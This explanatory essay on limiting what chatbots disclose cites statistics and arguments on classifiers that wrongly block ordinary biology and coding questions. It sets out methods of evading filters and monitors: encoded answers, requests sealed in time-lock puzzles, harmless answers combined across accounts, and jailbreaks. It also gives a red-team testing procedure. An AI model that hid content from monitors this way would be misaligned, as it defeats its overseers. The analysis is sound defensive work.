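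An average over all traffic also hides who gets the refusals. Someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday messages will probably never see one. If only 1% of the 10 million exchanges (another invented figure) concern biology or chemistry, and all 5,000 blocks fall among them, then 5% of those exchanges are blocked, a hundred times the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

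### The safety margin

Some false refusals are deliberate. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges overlap, so any threshold will block some harmless exchanges or let some harmful ones through. Anthropic sets its threshold low to create a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

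The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks as well as ordinary mistakes. An attack that makes a forbidden request look slightly more innocent may get the user the mostly harmless answers in the margin, but not the material it protects. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor in this way.

Suppose that a high threshold catches seven of the ten real attempts and wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless exchanges, while a lower one catches nine and wrongly blocks 38,000. (These figures are invented too.) Lowering the threshold then catches two more attempts but adds 33,000 false refusals, or 16,500 for each extra attempt caught. Most people would accept those refusals if each attempt could lead to an epidemic, but the refusals achieve nothing if the two users could get the same answer from a library or an open-weight model.

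Anthropic set a very wide margin in biology, releasing Fable 5 with almost all questions on the subject blocked. When the classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead, which is milder than a refusal. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure is little use to someone whose work is all in biology. In a self-published test from June 2026, seconds0 put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The sample is tiny, but high-school biology is already widely available by any sensible baseline.

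In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for this classifier with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model as a result. Students, clinicians and patients asking about lab results should benefit most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

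Such a large improvement in two months suggests that much of the original margin came from hastily written rules and protected nobody. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That is a fair defence as far as programmers and translators are concerned, since they got a better model sooner, but biologists had to use a weaker model or another company's. The same happened in software, where the classifier that Anthropic added after the June recall flags more routine coding and debugging.

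People with harmful aims bear very little of this burden, because they expect refusals, have no deadline, and don't have to explain refusals to an employer. Legitimate users at least need to know when a classifier has intervened. Anthropic at first hid the Fable 5 safeguards that limit help with developing leading language models. After researchers protested, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

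## Why checking each answer alone cannot be complete

A filter can enforce some restrictions without error. The one that stopped ChatGPT from printing "David Mayer" only had to find a particular string of letters, which a simple program can do perfectly. Most disclosure restrictions, however, concern what a text means or what someone could do with it. Several groups of researchers have proved that no filter can enforce such restrictions perfectly, under assumptions that real chatbots meet only in part. Anthropic's classifiers became much cheaper to run and probably more accurate between 2025 and 2026, but where those assumptions hold, further work cannot make them perfect.

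Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that a perfect filter must block every forbidden answer and pass every permitted one. A filter can meet either aim alone by blocking everything or blocking nothing. For a model that could produce any text of any length, they prove that a filter can meet both aims only if the restriction is "decidable", meaning that some algorithm can take any text and always finish with the right verdict. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that catches every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

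### Rice's theorem and forbidden programs

The best-known undecidable question is whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had an algorithm that always answered this correctly. They could then write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can detect it correctly in every program. For example, suppose a restriction forbids a program Q, such as a working exploit. Someone could combine Q with any harmless program E, so that E runs first and Q runs only if E stops. The combined program does something forbidden only if E stops, so a filter that judged all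 such combinations correctly would also determine whether E stops, which no algorithm can do for every E.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied the theorem to chatbots in *LLM Censorship*. Models write code, and operators want to block code that acts as malware, but no filter can identify all such code without also flagging harmless code. They add that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and chatbots give answers of limited length. They still expect filtering to be difficult in practice, since judging what a program will do has been a hard problem for virus scanners for decades.

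A limit on length makes a perfect filter possible in principle, because there are then finitely many answers and the filter could be a table with a verdict for each one. But for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of answers 100 tokens long would need about 10^470 entries. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable restriction, no general method can produce the right table from the length limit. A more practical exception is code that always finishes within a known number of steps, because a filter can run it and check what it does.

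Rice's theorem is about programs, so it applies better to exploits than to most other restricted information. A woman's address, for example, isn't a program, and people can tell what it reveals by reading it.

### Answers in disguise

For plain facts, Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument, which holds even when answers have limited length. It starts from the idea that encrypting a forbidden text doesn't make it harmless if the reader can decrypt it. Let P be the set of permitted texts among all texts up to some length. They make three assumptions:

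1. If a text x is forbidden, a reversible disguise g(x) is also forbidden whenever the user knows how to undo g.
2. The model can apply any reversible disguise that the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the finished answer and doesn't know which disguises the user can undo.

P is therefore either empty or contains every text, so the filter must block everything or allow everything. Suppose that text a is permitted and text b is forbidden. Some reversible rule turns b into a, so an answer that reads a could be an encoded form of b. Since the user may know how to undo the rule, the filter has to block a as well, which contradicts the assumption that a is permitted.

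If the travel company's chatbot uses "Have a lovely trip" to mean "the largest discount is 20%", a customer who knows the code learns the secret from a sentence that no filter would stop.

A perfect filter does exist for answers of limited length. Amer and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the proof above because the two results define the restriction differently. Their definition forbids a fixed set of texts, whatever the reader knows, while in the proof above the same text can be harmless to one reader and forbidden to another. The second definition is closer to what most operators want, because they care about what the user learns.

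The second assumption is the weakest of the three. Models make mistakes when they follow complicated rules, although Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to reduce them. The user also has to choose the disguise before seeing the answer. That is easy when the answer is one of four possible discounts, because the user can assign a harmless sentence to each. For a long text the user has never read, the disguise has to be a general rule such as encryption. This usually produces gibberish, which an operator can block without losing much.

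The third assumption no longer describes the best systems. Somebody has to tell the model which disguise to use, normally in the request, so a check that reads the request together with the answer can detect the instruction. Glukhov and colleagues say that their proof about disguise doesn't cover such checks. They also left checks that read a model's internal activity out of their analysis, though they doubt these would provide guarantees, since they rely on a trained detector that can make mistakes. Anthropic's current system uses both kinds of check.

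An operator can also block most disguised disclosures by limiting the chatbot to answers approved in advance. A travel company might manage with 200 of these, and staff could check the whole list. An encrypted secret would almost never match one of them. But the chatbot would then be little more than a menu, so few companies would want this for a general assistant.

Even a chatbot limited to a menu of approved replies can in theory leak information. A choice among N equally likely options carries log2(N) bits, so one reply from a list of 200 can carry at most 7.6 bits. A random discount code of eight letters and digits contains about 41 bits, so extracting it would take at least six replies, and the model would have to choose them according to the code. With only two approved replies, each reply could carry at most one bit, and extracting the code would take at least 42. The company can prevent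 this leak by not giving the chatbot the code.

### Filters that run faster than the model

A filter can catch a disguised request only if it can understand the request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have much less computing power than the models they guard. The paper treats this as the realistic case because, if the filter were as powerful as the model, the operator might as well use the filter as its chatbot, and would still need a way to make sure the filter was safe.

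Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing that extra machines can't shorten. One type of puzzle relies on this calculation:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n has to start with r, then square and take the remainder t times in a row. Someone who knows p and q can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is much quicker.

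With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings and gives 16. The shortcut divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and computes 2^4, which is also 16. Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows how to recover them from n. The sender can therefore quickly make a puzzle that takes everyone else a long time to open.

Suppose a forbidden request is sealed in such a puzzle and hidden in text that looks like an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing power can open the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the text from an innocent request. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model for which this works. If the model and the user share a secret key, even a much more powerful filter fails. Letting the filter reword requests instead of rejecting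 them doesn't solve the problem in general either.

The proof shows that such a model can exist, not that ChatGPT or Claude is one. Ball and colleagues designed their model to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and follow any instructions inside. They concede that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that seemed artificial in theory have caused real losses, as in 2016, when somebody exploited one in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal over $60 million.

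They also prove a result about filters for answers, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model does. This result matters less for disclosure restrictions because, in the proof, the harm in an answer is locked in a puzzle that takes far more computing to solve than the model uses, so an ordinary reader couldn't extract it either. The result fits plans whose harm appears only when someone carries them out. One of their examples is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customers.

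Ball and colleagues conclude that no external filter can guarantee safety without access to the model's internals. This supports using probes, which read the model's activations. To obey a request hidden in a puzzle, the model must first solve the puzzle, and the decoded request may then show up in its activations. A probe would therefore not have to solve the puzzle itself, although one trained on ordinary requests could still fail to recognise the decoded request.

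### Harmless answers that add up

A filter can judge every exchange correctly and still let a user get forbidden information, because several permitted answers can together imply the forbidden one. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* calls someone who gets information this way an inferential adversary. The paper counts this adversary as successful if they become more confident in the forbidden answer, even when no reply contains the forbidden text that a jailbreak would need to elicit.

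Leakage, in their sense, is therefore a change in belief. Their score, which compares the adversary's belief in the correct answer before and after the replies, is simplest when the adversary ends up certain. It then equals the uncertainty that the replies have removed. Suppose that a travel company's largest discount is 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, and that a competitor considers all four equally likely. Using logarithms to base 2, the score for learning the right figure is

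1 × log2(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits

If the chatbot's rules allow each reply to reveal up to half a bit, four replies can settle the question without any of them breaking the rules, provided that none repeats what another has revealed.

In the calculation, the adversary's starting belief reflects public knowledge. The table shows how much is left to protect if public sources have already ruled out some of the four discounts.

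| Discounts ruled out | Possible answers left | Bits left to protect | Half-bit replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the competitor already knows the answer, so the chatbot can say it outright without leaking anything.

The starting belief is harder to choose than it appears in the table. An operator doesn't know what each user has read, so Glukhov and colleagues require the limit on leakage to hold for every starting belief in some chosen range. If that range includes the beliefs of people who have never searched for the answer, even a fact on CISA's website counts as leakage. If it includes only the beliefs of people who have read everything public, putting together three scattered records about a private person counts as no leakage. The score measures only what people believe, so it doesn't count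 the six hours this saves a stalker.

Replies can also reveal more together than they do separately. For example, one reply might say that the largest customer discount is five points below the staff discount, and another that the staff discount is 20%. Either sentence alone says little about the customer discount, but together they give it exactly. Glukhov and colleagues include this in their limit for k replies:

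total leakage ≤ k × ε + D

Here ε is the most that any one reply may leak on average, and D accounts for how the replies depend on one another. D is zero if each reply is independent of the others after accounting for the adversary's uncertainty. Checking each reply separately can control ε but not D, because D depends on the other replies.

Glukhov and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two small AI models, acting as adversaries, each questioned a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, which had filters on its requests and answers. The test used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the filter classed as unsafe. In biology, combining permitted answers gave an average leakage score of 0.95 with one adversary and 0.59 with the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a standard automated jailbreak. If the score uses natural logarithms, 0.95 is roughly equivalent to raising confidence in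 the right answer from 25% to 81%, and 0.43 to raising it from 25% to 55%.

The filters also flagged fewer exchanges in attacks that combined answers. With the first adversary, they flagged about one exchange for every three such attacks in biology, compared with more than one per jailbreak attack. The results in chemistry were weaker, and for one adversary the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that a jailbreak success rate can miss a good deal of leakage, but not what someone could achieve against a current system, because the models are from 2024 and the questions are multiple-choice.

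### What limiting leakage costs

An operator could enforce a strict limit by sometimes withholding its answers at random. Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence that gives the model's real reply with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where

t = ε / (the most that any single reply could leak)

or t = 1 if that ratio is above 1. Suppose that an unrestricted reply could leak up to half a bit, and that the operator wants ten replies to leak no more than a quarter of a bit in total. If the replies are independent, each may leak 0.025 bits on average, so t is 0.025 / 0.5, or 5%. The system would leave 19 of every 20 requests unanswered wherever it used this defence, and honest users would lose 95% of its value there.

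A cleverer defence could do better, but only up to a point. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every defence that keeps leakage below ε. In simplified form, it is

what an honest user learns ≤ ε + U + A

U is how uncertain someone who already knew the forbidden answer would still be about the answer to the honest user's question. A is how much the reply reveals about permitted answers to the adversary's question. If someone wants help with a birthday message, knowing how to make a weapon wouldn't help them write it, so U is large and the limit hardly matters. If a virologist's question is almost the same as the forbidden one, U is close to zero. The virologist can then learn little more than the adversary is allowed to, unless the reply mostly concerns permitted answers.

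This explains why better classifiers can't eliminate every false refusal. Anthropic greatly reduced biology refusals by rewriting its rules, which worked because many of the blocked questions had little to do with weapons. But when the virologist and the adversary need the same information, the operator can help the virologist only by letting the adversary learn it too, or by finding out who is asking.

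A refusal can itself reveal information, but the random defence also assumes that it doesn't. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, found that a filter that stops a model from repeating its training data can reveal what was in that data, including secret keys the model had not memorised.

### From the theorems to a working filter

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't determine how often a filter will fail. Even if a filter must make infinitely many mistakes, nearly all of them may be on texts that no user will ever see. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter catches every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The filter in the proof has a correct verdict for each of the texts that make up nearly all use, and blocks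 everything else. Nobody could write such a filter for a real chatbot, but its existence means the theorem sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use.

A determined user doesn't follow the ordinary pattern of use. Amer and colleagues describe the resulting loss with a simple formula:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ is the adversary's chance of getting a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that such an answer causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that one use in a million is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success causes at least $10 million of harm. The expected loss is then at least 50 cents per use, or $5 million over 10 million uses, even if the filter makes almost no mistakes on everyone else's requests. No theorem gives the value of σ, so an operator has to measure it by testing.

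In the 2024 conference version of their first paper, *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues concede that their results concern the worst case. Adversaries may not be able to find or exploit the programs that a filter can't judge, so requiring a filter to verify every program may be too cautious. They are more concerned about disguises and combined answers, which they think people could use reliably.

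Disguising a request and combining harmless answers both take some skill. A disguise can also make the model's answers less accurate, as evading Anthropic's older classifiers did. To combine harmless answers, a user has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. Experts may already know this, but they also have less to learn from the system. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial often couldn't tell which materials they needed, so they would probably have struggled to break the larger task into the right questions. This protection is weakening, because in the 2024 experiment small AI models broke down the task and combined the answers, and anyone can download such models.

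An operator that reviews many requests together can detect combinations that a check on a single answer misses, but only among the requests it receives. According to the 2024 version, a user can spread the questions over several accounts or different companies' models, so that no operator sees the whole set. Each company's chatbot may leak only a little, while the combined answers are enough to reveal the restricted information.

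Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions for AI agents, such as deleting a file, if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. The monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do. This doesn't help much with disclosure, because the action to prevent is delivering a text, and the monitor still has to judge whether that text is forbidden.

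For this reason, Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effect state which errors the operator may make, how often, in what kind of use and against what kind of adversary, instead of using the word "never". China's standard already limits both wrong answers and wrong refusals, but it doesn't specify an adversary. A travel company can still promise that its chatbot will never print the exact string of a discount code, but a filter alone doesn't justify promising that no customer will ever work the code out.

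## Restricting who may ask, and acting on misuse

When a virologist and an attacker send a chatbot the same question, an operator with one rule for everyone has to refuse both or answer both. The operator can instead find out who is asking and run the same model with different safeguards for different people. It can also keep records, search them later and act against users who misuse the system.

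### One model with several sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable 5, while Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5 as available only to approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this division for version 5.1 of both models, with Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted users in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

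Fable 5, the public model, blocks work on exploits because, according to Anthropic, a security tester's exploit differs from a thief's in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The block applies until the company can better limit such work to people it knows to be legitimate. Anthropic also aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, while letting it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. As a safety margin, however, it blocks a large fraction of the work it means to allow. Vetted users therefore gain some help that a rival model would give to anyone.

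OpenAI similarly divides users of GPT-6 Astra into three groups. Verified defenders get Daybreak Blue, most people get standard access, and higher-risk accounts face a stricter limit. The rule applied to a request for a working Log4Shell exploit can therefore depend on which group the user is in.

Providers can also restrict answers by age. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as behaviour, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, even if the detail is available elsewhere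 online.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a tester at a four-person security firm wants a model to write exploits to use on her clients' systems. She applies for access and states her purpose. The operator checks her identity, then checks that the firm exists and employs her, because even a genuine passport doesn't show where she works. The operator can also ask for a contract in which a client authorises the testing.

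If the operator approves her, it has to decide what the approval covers. Her work requires exploits but not virology, so the operator has no reason to relax the biology safeguards. A narrow scope also limits the damage if the approval was a mistake. The operator can use logs to compare what she does with what she said she would do, and withdraw access if the two don't match. It should also withdraw access when she leaves the firm. Approvals need an expiry date because nobody might think to report her departure.

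Vetting suits dual-use information, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 legitimate testers and ten attackers want help with exploits, and vetting admits 80% of the testers and 5% of the attackers. The programme would help 800 testers and an average of 0.5 attackers. Refusing everyone would deny help to all ten attackers, but also to all 1,000 testers.

A travel company can use a simpler version to protect its discount rules. Staff log in to a chatbot that has the rules in its prompt. Customers use a separate one that doesn't, so they can't extract the rules however skilfully they ask.

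Identity checks do much less to protect private addresses, because a violent former partner can prove who he is. The operator would need to know why he wants the address, and he can lie about that.

### Stolen logins and excluded researchers

In the invented example, vetting wrongly excludes 200 testers. They will probably include many freelancers, students and people at small or foreign institutions, whose credentials take longer to check. Large companies have an easier route, since Anthropic tells customers who want a limited-access model to contact their account team. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* says vetted individuals can also get Mythos 5.1, which should help some of the freelancers.

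People who fail vetting can go elsewhere, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to help it investigate an attack. The operator then loses the customer and has no record of what they ask elsewhere. The ten attackers can also switch, so vetting denies them only the help that open-weight models can't yet provide.

Approved accounts are also worth stealing. If thieves steal 1% of the 800 accounts each year, eight attackers get in that way, sixteen times as many as got through the vetting. An operator in this position should spend more on protecting logins than on examining applications. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers. A physical security key makes a login harder to steal, but it won't stop an approved user from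 lending the account to an unvetted colleague.

Thorough checks are practical for a few thousand applicants but not for the general public, and in June 2026 Anthropic couldn't even verify its users' nationality. Most users will stay in the unvetted tier, where the operator knows little about them except what they type.

### Patterns across many requests

A series of exchanges can reveal misuse that none of them shows alone. Someone who tries hundreds of times to get one forbidden answer leaves a long run of refusals. Someone else may collect harmless answers that add up to a forbidden one. If an approved account has been used for a year to test web servers and is suddenly used on power stations, somebody else may be using it. Anthropic says it can detect espionage and data-extortion campaigns only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together.

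Looking at many exchanges from the same user also helps, because a single block by a classifier is nearly always a mistake. At the 0.05% false-refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages a month will on average have one wrongly blocked every two months. The chance of five or more false blocks in one month is roughly 1 in 6,000, so a user with that many is worth investigating.

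Blocks alone are not enough to justify a ban, because false blocks mostly affect people who work on sensitive subjects. If the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of biology questions, a biologist who asks 100 of them has about a 56% chance of getting at least five blocks. Somebody has to read the conversations to tell her apart from an attacker.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected misuse. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers assess it in light of the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

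Reviewers can sometimes link accounts that look separate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes banning a cluster of accounts used to create political comments and cartoons for use in the United States. Their users wrote in Chinese, reached ChatGPT through VPNs and repeatedly used terms typical of China's public-security system. They were producing propaganda rather than seeking forbidden information, but reviewers could use the same signs to link accounts that split a dangerous question between them.

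Companies can also share what they find, which helps against users who spread their questions over several chatbots. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, October 2025) reported that OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024 and shared information with partners where appropriate.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

An operator can't search conversations it has deleted, so from 9 June 2026 Anthropic kept every prompt and answer from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. The change affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers, but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the new rule overrode those agreements and that businesses could not opt out.

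By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Stored text is still a privacy risk because thieves can steal it and governments can demand it, whereas a provider that keeps no conversations has none to hand over. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and another 28 emergency requests.

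A thirty-day retention period is also short for catching a patient user. If someone asks one revealing question every six weeks, the stored conversations never include two of those questions at once unless an automated check flags the first. Keeping conversations longer would catch more of these users but also expose everyone else's conversations for longer.

Customers objected strongly to the rule. According to Willing, banks, healthcare providers and law firms found that they couldn't use the models, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledged that retention "carries real costs for us with customers", but defended it as a way to study jailbreaks and reduce the harm they do. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change its mind because "they'll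 see it in the revenue".

It did so in less than three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The system will roll out gradually from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. For those customers, Anthropic presumably has to rely mainly on checks made as each request arrives. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic charges nothing for the new system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for the storage.

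Customers can also decide who reviews flagged activity. That should work well against a thief with a stolen login, since the customer wants to catch the thief. It looks weaker when the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because they may be choosing the reviewers. Anthropic calls the system "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use", but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

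### The Wall Street Journal investigation

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after its upgrade the previous summer. OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Some users received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees said a high-school biology student could follow. *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* (Herald Business) reports that the subjects included a toxin banned under international conventions and ways of spreading pathogens.

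Experts who read the conversations judged some answers "deadly accurate", but that doesn't settle how much the answers increased the users' ability to cause harm. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* treats it as an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find. It is also unclear how many users meant harm and how many were testing the system. The novices' failures in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial are less reassuring about poisons, because some poisons take much less skill to make than a virus.

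OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police, according to people familiar with the matter cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Yeshiva World News says only that the company "did not always" report users. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the investigation, says one user received a detailed explanation of how to make a toxin and then apparently referred to killing his parents.

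OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It also said that its safeguards had become "significantly stronger" and that it contacts the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

A case in Canada had already shown that banning a user without a referral to the police can fail to prevent violence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged an 18-year-old's account in June 2025 and the company banned it without telling the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had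 not alerted the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

By April 2026, OpenAI's criteria allowed a referral even if the user had not discussed a target, means and timing. The man who mentioned his parents had given at least a target and a means, so a case like his would seem to deserve a referral under those criteria.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Outsiders would need figures from earlier quarters to tell whether OpenAI has become more willing to contact the police, and some record of outcomes to tell whether it reports the right people. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027.

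### What operators have to report

According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), no US federal statute obliges AI companies to report questions about creating weapons, so each company sets its own policy. By contrast, federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 21,000 a month, compared with roughly 70 police referrals a month in the third quarter. Much of that gap probably reflects differences in how common the two kinds of case are and how easy they are to recognise, but a legal duty also leaves a company less room to decide that a case isn't serious enough to report.

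California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These are events such as catastrophic harm or a dangerous loss of control over a model, so a user's question about a toxin would not normally count. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for updates to the law, including a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, but this duty wouldn't require companies to report users either.

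Two bills in Congress would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological and chemical threats. The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. This bill might cover a chatbot that gives out weapon instructions, depending on how it defines an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Because it regulates systems, it would not help the police find the person who asked for the instructions.

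### What a ban can still prevent

Banning a user prevents only future answers. Suppose that after each harmful answer there is a 10% chance that reviewers notice and ban the user. Someone who needs one answer always gets it, but someone who needs 20 has to avoid a ban after each of the first 19, and the chance of that is 0.9^19, or about 14%.

Even the longer project stops only if the ban lasts. A user who can open a new account keeps their earlier answers and continues. In this example, they would be banned about twice before getting the twentieth answer, which would inconvenience them but not stop them. OpenAI's efforts to detect new accounts therefore matter as much as the bans themselves.

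Bans deter people who have something to lose. The tester at the security firm could lose a tool she needs for her job, and her firm might lose access too. A person with a free account under a false name loses almost nothing. The threat of a ban therefore works best on vetted users, who are probably the least likely to misuse the system.

A police referral is a more serious threat and, unlike a ban, can lead someone to intervene after the model has answered. It can also send officers to the home of a novelist or a toxicology student. If companies report people more readily, some users with innocent but alarming questions will move to models on their own computers. Some dangerous users will move too, and no company will then be able to report them.

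A ban also stops the operator from seeing what the person does next. In another threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI describes banning a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs' movements. The company couldn't confirm whether anyone had used such a system.

Once someone has the instructions, other people have to prevent misuse. AI industry leaders have signed a letter asking Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for sequences that could help create a dangerous pathogen. Screening would work whether the buyer got the instructions from ChatGPT, an open-weight model or a library. A software attack involves no such supplier, but the software's maintainers can fix the flaw before someone exploits it.

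## Testing a restriction and responding when it is bypassed

An operator can train its model to refuse, add a classifier and vet some of its users, and still not know how much a determined user can get out of the system. To find out, someone has to attack the whole system as deployed. The operator also has to decide, preferably in advance, how it will respond when an attack succeeds. In 2026, GAO investigators got attack plans out of four well-known chatbots, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak that seems to have given users nothing they couldn't get from older models.

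### A test procedure

1. Choose the target questions. The tester writes down who must not learn what, then writes questions whose answers would tell them. For a restriction on exploits, these might be 50 requests for working exploits of varying difficulty. An expert notes in advance what a useful answer to each would contain. People who didn't build the safeguards should write the questions, because a company that writes its own, as China's standard allows, can set itself an easy exam. Some questions should stay secret so that nobody can train a classifier on them.
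2. Measure the baseline. People like those the restriction targets attempt the questions with search and other AI models, in a fixed amount of time.
3. Measure the unguarded model. Similar people attempt the questions using the operator's model with its safeguards switched off.
4. Attack the guarded system. Red-teamers with the accounts, tools and patience of a determined user try to get the same answers. Experts grade the answers from all three conditions without knowing which is which.
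5. Record the effort. For every attempt, including the failures, the tester logs the hours, requests, accounts and money it took, and whether and when the operator noticed.
6. Count false refusals, first in a sample of ordinary traffic and then separately among people who work on the subject.
7. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the classifier or the search tool. A new open-weight model is a reason to repeat step 2, since it may have raised the baseline.

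Users can always fall back on the baseline if the guarded system gives them less. Let b be the average score at the baseline, u the score with the unguarded model, and g the score that red-teamers reach with the guarded system. The restriction then withholds

withheld = u − max(g, b)

The table uses invented scores out of 100.

| Request | b | u | g | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Log4Shell works | 95 | 96 | 20 | 1 |
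| Exploits for newer flaws, when the model comes out | 40 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
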